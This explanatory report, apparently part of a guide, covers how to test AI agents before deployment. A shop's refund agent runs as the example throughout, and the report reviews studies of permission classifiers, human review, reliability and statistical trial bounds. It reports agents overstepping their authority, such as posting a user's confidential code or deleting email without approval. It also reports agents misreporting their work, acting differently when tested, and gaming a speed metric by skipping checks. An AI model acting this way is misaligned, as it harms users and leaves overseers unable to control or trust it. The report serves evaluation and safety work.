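Even if the experiment's figures hold up, beating an inattentive reviewer doesn't show that a system is safe enough. Suppose an agent wrongly tries to delete a production database once a month. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of these attempts would let through about 10 a year. With a classifier that catches 89%, the business would still lose its database about every nine months. If the shop's agent proposed 10 wrong $50 refunds a day, the same 11% miss rate would cost about $55 a day, which the owner might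 accept. The comparative standard therefore also needs an absolute limit, based on the consequences of the action.

The number of actions also matters. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, and that the agent runs for longer without stopping. A gate with a lower miss rate than a human reviewer can still let through more harm in total if the agent does much more work. With the experiment's figures, the agent would have to do nearly eight times as much work for that to happen. If the reviewer missed 20% and the gate missed 17%, a 25% increase would be enough.

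Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In March it wrote that moving from careful manual approval to auto mode was "arguably a regression", and it still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Why another study found an 81% miss rate

In spring 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested an earlier version of auto mode (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). Their benchmark, AmPermBench, consists of 128 requests for routine maintenance of computer systems, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting old files. The agent tried 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of these affected targets outside what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 (81%) and blocked about 20% of the legitimate actions. Some actions never go to the classifier. Among those it did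 review, it let through 70% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 32% of the legitimate ones.

Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands. In AmPermBench, a harmful action can look exactly like a harmless one, because the same command is fine for the user's own job but wrong for a colleague's. Ji and colleagues deliberately made the requests ambiguous and placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, so they describe their result as a stress test that isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

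The benchmark's labels, which mark whether each action was authorised, matter even more. Some requests ask for "my stale job", while others mention only "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers. In both cases, the benchmark permits the agent to cancel only the user's own jobs. An agent that cancels a colleague's job after the second kind of request is therefore marked as exceeding its authority, even though that rule wasn't in the request.

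In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark in November on newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's classifier missed 54% of the unauthorised actions, and the equivalents in OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 93% and 80%. In 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything its tools had returned.

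The researchers then added the missing rules to each request, such as a rule that the agent could delete only files belonging to a named user and project, and resubmitted the same actions. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false-block rate fell from 42% to 2%. (The 67% differs from the 54% because the classifier's output can vary for the same input.) Claude Code's figures rest on only 24 unauthorised actions, but the other two products improved in the same way.

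| Test | What counted as a wrong action | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real cases of an agent going too far | 17% | 0.4%, on ordinary work |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Acting on a target outside the user's authority, after an ambiguous request | 81% | 20% |
| Anthropic, August | A clearly dangerous command | 11% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, November | As in April, with a newer version | 54% | 37% |
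| Yang and colleagues, November | The same actions, with the rules stated | 8% | 2% |

The classifier changed between these tests, so improvements to it may explain a small part of the difference. But the last two rows use the same version and actions, and the miss rate still fell by more than 45 points. Yang and colleagues also tried stronger models as checkers, which didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to cut Claude Code's misses from 10 to one, but only because it refused to answer at the second stage of the review, which the product treats as a block. In another set of tasks, it wrongly blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, up from 23, which the miss rate alone would not have shown.

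The colleague's job is cancelled whether or not anyone stated a rule against it, though the 81% is arguably unfair because no reviewer can enforce an unstated rule. A user who approves actions personally also knows something the classifier doesn't, which is what jobs they meant. Neither team had people review these actions, so the 81% can't show whether auto mode is worse than human review. It does show that Anthropic's 89% applies to obvious danger and shouldn't be extended to cases where the danger depends on who owns what.

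Most of the refund agent's wrong refunds will be of the less obvious kind. A $50 refund to an honest customer looks the same as a $50 refund to someone who has already been refunded, unless the reviewer has the order history and a rule against paying twice. The owner can write such rules down, which in the November study improved the agents' own behaviour as well as the checking. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules stated, none proposed an unauthorised action. However, the researchers had taken the rules from the benchmark's answers, so the rules were complete, and a shop's first refund policy probably won't be.

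### What happens when users write the rules

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether ordinary people can set limits in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the 18 actions it proposed were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

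One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model allowed 8 actions and left the other 10 to the participant. The third group wrote its own policy before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and accessing private information.

Participants who wrote policies blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, 97 of 245 (about 40%), compared with 60% in the group that reviewed everything and 54% in the group with the model. After adjustment, the gap between the policy group and the full-review group was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32). The gap between the policy group and the model group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

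Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When prompted, they approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they saw. Only 15 excessive actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for excessive actions that the same participant had previously said the assistant should never take. Writing a policy reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the time saved, after subtracting the time spent writing the policy, was too small to be reliable.

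Broad categories were part of the problem. A rule of "never" for spending would have blocked the airport ride that the user had asked for. But broad categories don't fully explain it, because every action involving private information was excessive, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" for that category. The study was also a short simulation that involved no real money or messages. Yan added extra participants to the policy group after the random assignment ended, though the result was similar without them.

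The experiment's estimate of how good human review is, the second available, is far higher than Anthropic's. People who reviewed every action blocked 60% of the excessive ones, or 68% excluding a harmless call to the airport that nearly everybody approved. They approved 94% of the necessary actions. The conditions favoured them, since reviewing was their only task, it took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. Anthropic's testers had programming to do and saw one dangerous command in a long run of safe ones. A gate that misses 17% would do better than both groups, and one that misses 54% would do better than only Anthropic's testers.

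### Can the shop improve its review?

The clerk's situation mixes the two. Reviewing refunds is the clerk's actual job, but there are 1,000 a day and perhaps only 10 are wrong. Neither 13.6% nor 60% is a safe guess for the clerk's miss rate, so the owner should measure it by adding invented claims that break the rules to the normal queue. Giving the agent and its automatic checks the same claims would make the comparison fair, as long as some are subtle and the owner also counts how many honest claims each side rejects.

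Asking for approval less often would probably help. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* makes much the same case as Anthropic does, but about Cursor, another coding tool, where automated review is now the default for new users. Their classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations are interrupted. They did not measure how well people review, so their figures are better evidence of convenience than of safety. If a similar check sent 4% of the shop's refunds to the clerk, the clerk would have 40 to review each day, which would take 40 minutes instead of the nearly 17 hours needed to review them all.

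A shorter queue doesn't guarantee good decisions. In Yan's experiment, the model passed all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. The prompts described each action in neutral terms and did not recommend an answer. A prompt that gave the reason for the flag, such as "this customer has already had a refund for this order", might work better, though the experiment didn't test that. Yan suggests offering narrower rules based on a person's repeated decisions, and adding a short countdown before reversible actions so that the user can cancel them.

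The owner could also move the clerk's effort from single refunds to the refund policy. Users readily reject plans, which suggests that people engage when they have something substantial to decide, and the November results suggest that clear rules make a large difference. Some of those rules can go into the payment tool's code, so that neither the clerk nor a classifier has to apply them. If the clerk then catches most of the planted claims in a queue of 40, an unsupervised agent should have to match that performance, not the clerk's performance at the end of a day of 1,000 claims.

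## What must be tested besides success at the task?

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that an agent completed. The shop owner also needs to know whether the agent would treat the same claim the same way tomorrow, whether a customer's spelling mistakes would confuse it, and whether it states lower confidence when it is wrong. An agent that passes all of these tests might still take actions that nobody authorized.

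### What a time horizon leaves out

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how much agents can do, called the time horizon. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task that METR predicts it will complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A refund takes the clerk about a minute, far less than these horizons, but the newest models may still get it wrong.

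But a model fails about half the tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon. It fails less often on shorter ones, and the shop needs to know how much less, because refunds are very short tasks that require very high reliability. If the model gets 1% of refunds wrong, that is 10 mistakes a day. METR does not publish a horizon for 99% success. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

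A task that takes a person little time isn't always easy for an AI agent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Tasks that take people about 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rose sharply between 30 minutes and 5 hours.

METR's tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The November update added some that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. For a refund claim, the shop can check its database to see whether it has already refunded the order, but someone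 has to judge whether a blurry photograph shows a broken vase.

### Consistency

An agent can reach a 50% success rate in different ways. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The average doesn't show which tasks fall into each group.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this as part of consistency, one of their four dimensions of reliability. The others are robustness, predictability and safety, and all four recur in the standards of safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on tasks from two benchmarks, running each task five times. From τ-bench, which simulates customer service, they used 26 of its airline tasks, which involve refunds, cancellations and changes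 to bookings. The second benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning.

Their main measure of consistency is whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If p is the share of runs of a task that succeed, then

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)².

If the agent succeeds in all 5 of 5 runs of a task, p is 1 and the score is (2 − 1)² = 1. If it succeeds in 3 of 5, p is 0.6 and the score is (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04.

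| Successes in 5 runs | p | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because the formula, by design, doesn't measure whether the repeated result is right. Suppose the shop receives 100 kinds of claim, all equally common. One agent handles 60 kinds correctly every time and the other 40 wrongly every time. A second agent handles every kind correctly in 3 runs out of 5. Both are right 60% of the time, but the first scores 1 and the second 0.04. The owner can find the 40 kinds that the first agent gets wrong and send them to the clerk. That won't work with the second agent, because it sometimes fails on every kind, and two customers with identical claims may get different answers. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this could damage a company's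 reputation and perhaps expose it to legal claims.

The second agent would look much better on a test that gave it several attempts. If its runs are independent, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only an 8% chance of succeeding in all five. Its developer could truthfully report that it can handle 99% of claims, even though it would get 40% of them wrong when the shop used it.

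Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Five runs give only a rough estimate, which tends to be too high, since an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average.

Rabanser and colleagues also compared the steps agents took from one run to the next. The agents chose much the same types of action, but the order varied more. Order can matter a great deal for refunds, because an agent that looks up the customer's earlier refunds before paying can stop a duplicate, while looking them up afterwards only reveals the mistake. A test that checked only whether the right customers received money would not reveal that an agent sometimes pays before looking.

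### Robustness

Real claims differ from test claims in small ways, and tools sometimes break. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the agent's success rate under altered conditions by its normal success rate, capping the score at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.8. In separate tests, they made tools fail, changed the format of data (such as 2025-01-15 to January 15, 2025), and had another model reword the instructions with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

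Most models coped well with broken tools and new formats. Rewording caused more trouble, though the amount varied widely between models. This is odd, because a timeout seems a more serious problem than a customer who writes "refund pls, never came". One possible reason is that the test of broken tools was fairly mild. It triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so only about 2% of calls would end in a fault that the agent has to handle.

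The shop should therefore test its own worst case, which is probably a payment tool that sends the money but times out before confirming it. An agent that treats the timeout as a failure and tries again will pay the customer twice.

Rewording is easier to test because the shop has years of real messages from customers. The owner can take one claim, write it in the style of 20 different customers, and see whether the decision changes.

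### Predictability

An agent that makes mistakes may still be usable if it reports low confidence in the cases it gets wrong, because the shop can send those to the clerk. Two properties of its confidence scores matter, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. If the agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the refunds to which it gives 80% confidence turn out to be right. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right decisions from wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by taking every possible pair of one success and one failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence.

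An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to discriminate between its right and wrong answers. Suppose an agent gets 900 of 1,000 refunds right and gives 90% confidence to each of them. That confidence matches its accuracy, but a clerk can't tell which 100 refunds to check. Another agent, also right 900 times, gives 95% to every correct refund and 30% to every wrong one. Its confidence levels are slightly off, but the clerk could find all 100 mistakes by checking only the refunds marked 30%.

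Rabanser and colleagues combine the two properties in a version of the Brier score:

predictability = 1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The second agent scores 0.99 and the first 0.91. A score of 0.91 looks respectable for an agent whose confidence is useless for deciding what to check, so the owner should ask for the discrimination figure separately.

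Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. But on τ-bench, the benchmark closest to the shop's work, all the agents were still overconfident. For most of them, setting aside the cases they were least confident about improved accuracy no more than setting aside cases at random, so their confidence wouldn't help a clerk choose which refunds to check. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

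The researchers asked each agent for its confidence after it had finished the task, but by then a refund agent would have issued the refund. The shop would have to ask before payment, and should test whether the answers it gets then are as good as those given afterwards.

### Safety, and the overall results

Safety in this framework depends on how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are. The rules for τ-bench cover unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, identity checks, customers' personal data and customers who talk the agent out of a policy. An agent that skips the identity check breaks a rule even if the caller is the account holder, because the next caller may not be. The most recent models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare, but the most common violation for every model was financial, such as a wrong charge or refund.

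Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard limit, so an agent that falls short of it can't compensate with high scores elsewhere. Their overall reliability score covers only consistency, robustness and predictability, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. For example, if an agent scored 0.8 on each of these three dimensions and caused a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks, its safety score would be 0.99. Including safety in the average would raise this dangerous agent's overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85.

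Over 24 months of model releases, success rates rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's narrow set of tools gives agents fewer ways to fail. If so, that is encouraging for a refund agent that can only look up orders, read a policy and issue refunds.

Reliability still needs to be tested as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but they say current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. That was true of the models they tested, the newest of which came out in May 2026. Stronger models have appeared since, and one of them may be close to perfect on a narrow enough task, but the owner would still have to run the tests to find out.

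The study has other limits. It used two benchmarks with one harness for each, and it excluded deliberate attacks. An AI model judged the violations. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each word, to zero where possible. Agents that run at a higher temperature may be less consistent than these results suggest.

The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier team had found errors in the other 24. Agents appeared better calibrated on those 26 than on the full set, partly because the faulty answer key had marked some confident, correct answers as wrong. A shop that writes its own test claims could easily make the same mistake, so somebody who knows the refund policy should check the expected answers before anyone blames the agent.

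### Staying within authority

Suppose a customer asks whether a late parcel qualifies for a refund, and the agent issues one instead of answering. The parcel qualifies, the amount is right and the customer is happy. A test of outcomes would probably count this as a success, although neither the customer nor the shop had asked for a refund to be issued.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this kind of failure. They expanded 44 documented cases of agents going beyond their instructions into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, a definition of finishing the job, and a list of actions the instruction doesn't authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. One agent finished the job by reporting the correct fix, but it had exceeded its authority by posting the user's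 confidential code on the forum from the user's own account.

They ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. Across configurations, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

The agent exceeded its authority in 19.1% of the 6,327 runs in which it finished the job, almost the same share as in all runs. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks but also had the worst single result. More reasoning made no overall difference, as the rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The harness mattered for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and 19% in the third, which is another reason to test the exact combination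 of model and harness that the shop will use.

The agents were also only slightly less likely to take an unauthorised action when it would do direct harm. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in this respect, they took the action in 17.9% of runs when it would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ordinary pressures in the task led agents to take unauthorised actions at least as often as planted malicious instructions did.

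The 19.2% is probably higher than the rate at which agents exceed their authority in everyday work, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from known failures and deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible. But they counted only the unauthorised actions listed for each task, so they could have missed others. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, so the benchmark doesn't show what happens over a day of continuous work.

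Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. After adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and field, their odds of doing so were about 40% lower (95% confidence interval: 25% to 52% lower). Asking may not have caused the difference, because some tasks may have had clearer boundaries, which would make it easier both to see that a question was needed and to stay within the limits.

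The simulated user was also unusually dependable, because it always answered and was set up to refuse any proposal that exceeded the agent's authority. People are less strict. Yan's participants approved nearly half of the excessive actions that a model had passed to them. A shop that relies on its agent to ask should test both the agent's questions and the clerk's answers.

For the refund agent, the most useful test cases are probably requests just outside the grant. A customer might ask for a new delivery address along with the refund, a refund on a relative's order, or two payments of $40 on one $80 item. The last is a good test because each payment is below the $50 limit in the payment tool's code, so both would go through unless the agent refused or the code had another rule against it.

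### Why a good test may not carry over to use

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on social media how an agent had deleted much of her email. She had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well. She then connected it to her real inbox and told it to suggest what to delete but not to act without her approval. It began deleting messages anyway, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. By Yue's account, the real inbox was so large that the software running the agent had to condense the agent's working history, and the condensed version left out her instruction to wait.

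More runs on the test inbox would not have revealed the problem, because the inbox was too small for the harness to condense anything. The shop's owner would need test cases as large and untidy as the real ones, such as a customer with hundreds of orders or a 60-message complaint. The $50 limit would still apply after any condensing, because it is in the payment tool's code.

Broader data also show differences between test results and results in use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the time horizons derived from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's results would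 predict. Naam extrapolated the benchmark horizons from a general index of model performance, so part of the gap may come from that extrapolation. But METR gives reasons to expect a gap in this direction. Its tasks are cleaner than real work and need little background knowledge, and agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it.

The shop can't count on noticing the failures that its tests missed. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, found 4,367 Reddit posts that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user hadn't expected. They sorted the failures into 23 types, including overstepping authority, misreporting what the agent did, and continuing to run without making progress. The researchers then presented such failures to 73 experienced users, who rated the most severe types as the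 hardest to notice. These ratings are impressions, not measured detection rates, but they suggest that a month without complaints is weak evidence that nothing serious has gone wrong. For example, customers will complain about being refused a refund, but mostly not about receiving one they weren't owed.

Models may also act differently when they recognise a test. Invented customers with names like "Test User 3" and tidy order histories make a test easier to recognise. If an agent is more careful with them than with real customers, the test will overstate how well it behaves, and running more of the same test won't correct the error. One remedy is to mix past claims, with the names changed, in among live ones, so that the agent has little to tell them apart. Another is to let the agent propose decisions on the real queue for a few weeks while the clerk still makes every payment. This tests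 the agent on real claims in real volume, but it leaves out anything customers would try only once they knew that no person was checking.

### Testing one agent does not certify a group

At busy times the owner might run 20 copies of the refund agent, perhaps with shared notes on how to handle difficult claims. A test of a single copy shows only how it behaves when no other agent has influenced it, so copies running together may behave differently.

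Rabanser and colleagues tested agents one at a time and left groups to future research, but they describe how errors could spread between agents. If one agent invents a fact, the agents that work from its output can accept it as true. Several agents then fail together, and the failure is difficult to detect. In the shop, one copy might wrongly note that a courier has lost a whole day's parcels, and the others might then refund every customer who asks about a parcel from that day.

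Bad habits could spread through the notes too. Suppose the shop rates its agents by how quickly they close claims. One copy finds that it can close claims faster by marking the order history as checked without opening it, and records this in the shared notes as a useful shortcut. A copy that passed every test when tested alone might then do the same. This would be worse than 20 agents making unrelated mistakes, because most of the day's refunds would go out without a check of the order history.

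Copies that don't share notes or records have much less opportunity to pick up errors from one another, so keeping them apart is a reasonable precaution and makes the results of single tests more relevant. The copies still aren't fully independent, because they run on the same model. A claim that fools one will often fool the others, so using one copy to check another's refunds may add less protection than it seems to.

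If the agents do have to work together, the owner should test the group as it will run. That includes planting a bad example, such as a false shortcut in the shared notes, and counting how many agents follow it. Repeating the test after deleting the note would show whether the agents keep using the shortcut once the example is gone.

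## How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the refund agent handles 10 test claims and gets all of them right. An agent that gets one refund in 20 wrong would still do this about 60% of the time, so a clean record doesn't prove that an agent never errs. The owner can use the record to set an upper limit on how often the agent errs, and decide whether that limit is low enough.

### The zero-failure bound

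Let p be the agent's true error rate, meaning the share of refunds it would get wrong in the long run. The chance that one trial is clean is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the chance that n trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that gets 10% of refunds wrong has a 35% chance of 10 clean trials, and one that gets half wrong has about a 0.1% chance.

The owner can rule out any error rate that would have made the clean record very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" usually means a chance below 5%. The highest error rate that the owner can't rule out is therefore the one that gives a chance of exactly 5%:

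(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For 10 clean trials, the bound is 25.9%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a paper on the decisions that AI agents face repeatedly, credits this approximation, known as the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

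| Clean trials, no failures | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three | Wrong refunds a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 259 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 30 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

With 299 clean trials, the shop could still be paying 10 wrong refunds a day. Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many trials. If grading a trial takes a minute, 299 trials take five hours and 2,995 take about 50.

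The 95% means that an agent with an error rate above 1% on refunds would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of completing 299 trials without an error. An owner who wants that chance to be below 1 in 100 needs 459 clean trials, and one who can accept 1 in 10 needs 230.

Testing several action classes raises the owner's chance of being misled, because each test gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that many separate 95% bounds don't give 95% confidence that all of them hold. For five action classes, the owner could test each at 99% confidence, which takes 459 clean trials per class and keeps the overall chance of a wrong pass at or below 5%.

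### When a trial fails

One wrong refund in 299 trials raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%. To get back to 1%, the owner would need 473 trials in total with only that one failure, or 628 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies learned by trial and error, finds that meeting a looser target, a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

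The owner should fix the number of trials and the permitted number of failures before starting. Extending a 299-trial test to 473 trials after one failure gives the agent a second chance to pass. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% would have a 5.0% chance of passing at 299 trials and a further 2.6% chance of passing at 473, so the test would provide less than 95% confidence.

A test that permits no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that gets one refund in 1,000 wrong would fail a 299-trial test 26% of the time. If the owner plans for 628 trials and permits up to two failures, the same agent fails only about 3% of the time, and the test is just as strict about agents with error rates above 1%. For a shop with 1,000 claims a day, the extra trials are probably worth it.

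The owner should also fix any other adjustable part of the system before the test. For example, the agent might pay only when its confidence is above some threshold and send everything else to the clerk. If the owner chose the threshold that did best on the test cases, its score would be partly due to luck. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to qualify business agents for deployment, chooses such thresholds on one set of cases and freezes them before testing on 375 others. Its bound covers only the cases that the agent handles itself, because the paper assumes a success rate for the human reviewers who take the rest.

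### Small error rates over many actions

Errors accumulate within a task. A refund might take the agent five steps: reading the message, finding the order, checking for earlier refunds, applying the policy and paying. If each step goes right 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the agent gets 95.1% of refunds right (0.99⁵) and about 49 in every 1,000 wrong. A task with 50 such steps would succeed 61% of the time, and one with 100 steps 37%. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than this, and one whose early mistakes cause later ones may do worse, so measurements of long runs are more informative than the formula.

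Errors also accumulate across tasks. The chance of at least one failure in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Error rate per action | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The shop can tolerate a few failures, so its owner mostly cares about the expected number of failures, which is the error rate times the number of refunds. For an action that nobody can undo, the chance of even one failure matters more. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, each with a 0.01% chance of wrongly deleting the production database. The chance of a wrongful deletion would be 9.5% on any one day and 95% over 30 days. That error rate would still be possible after about 30,000 clean trials.

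### Deriving a promotion rule from a stated tolerance

An organisation could let an agent act alone after a round number of approved actions, such as 10. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, instead calculate the number from the error rate that the operator is willing to tolerate. They work at Pheo, which sells OATS, a runtime gate with a promotion rule of this kind, so they have an interest in persuading operators that they need one. The mathematics is the zero-failure bound turned round:

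N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − tolerated error rate), rounded up.

The agent must get N approvals in a row for one class of action on one resource, such as a code repository. A rejection resets the count to zero.

| Action class | Tolerated error rate | Approvals in a row | Average approvals needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files, writing documentation or tests | 10% | 29 | 202 |
| Running ordinary shell commands | 5% | 59 | 392 |
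| Changing business logic, merging code | 2% | 149 | 965 |
| A stricter tolerance, for illustration | 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |
| Using credentials, deploying software, deleting repositories | None | Never promoted | – |

The groupings and tolerances are the paper's suggestions. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that the product still required 10 clean approvals for every class it could promote. They also caution against reading 25.9%, the highest error rate that 10 clean approvals can't rule out, as the chance that the next action will fail. If someone starts out considering every error rate equally likely, that chance is 1 in 12, or about 8.3%. The objection to 10 is that it's too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time.

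A shop owner who could accept losing $100 a day to wrong refunds would tolerate two wrong $50 refunds in 1,000, or 0.2%. The formula then requires 1,497 clean refunds, about a day and a half of claims. If the owner could accept losing only $50 a day, it would require 2,995. Basing the rule on a tolerance is better than choosing a round number because anyone who disagrees with the result can dispute the tolerance directly.

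But the reset also lets an agent keep trying until it has a lucky run, so even the agent assumed in the table's last column, whose error rate is exactly the tolerated one, eventually gets promoted. If the requirement is 299 correct refunds in a row, an agent that gets 1% wrong would need about 1,900 refunds on average to pass, or two days at the shop. An agent that gets 2% wrong would need about 21,000, or three weeks. For a busy agent, the owner should therefore limit the number of attempts or use a test of fixed length.

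Rare actions accumulate trials too slowly. If an agent deletes old customer records once a month, 299 clean deletions would take almost 25 years. Taneja and Weber concede that several hundred approvals are plausible only for frequent, low-consequence work. For rarer actions, they suggest treating the calculation as a record of what an operator can't responsibly automate. Under their scheme, some actions never qualify, however good the record, because they would still be irreversible.

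### How far testing can go

The number of trials needed is manageable for refunds. For a prescription agent, a hospital might tolerate one dangerous error in 100,000 renewals, and it would take about 300,000 clean trials to show that the agent meets that standard. If a pharmacist needed 10 minutes to grade each trial, grading them all would take 50,000 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argue that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that aircraft and similar systems require. They ask what someone with no prior beliefs about a program should conclude after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

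t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 114 years.

Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the most frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In one military-style command and control system, reaching a given average time between failures at first required testing for 22 times that average, and later for 70 times that average. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

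Littlewood and Strigini consider whether other evidence could justify the confidence that testing can't. If a development method has succeeded on all 10 of its projects, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next project to succeed with a probability of only 11/12, or 92%. Mathematical proofs can show that a program matches a formal description, but the description may not match the world. Combining several kinds of evidence justifies somewhat more confidence, but not enough to claim a failure rate of one in a billion. They advise designing the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on the software being that good. British nuclear guidelines at the time, for example, never allowed an assumed failure rate better than 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software.

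The same problem arises with self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

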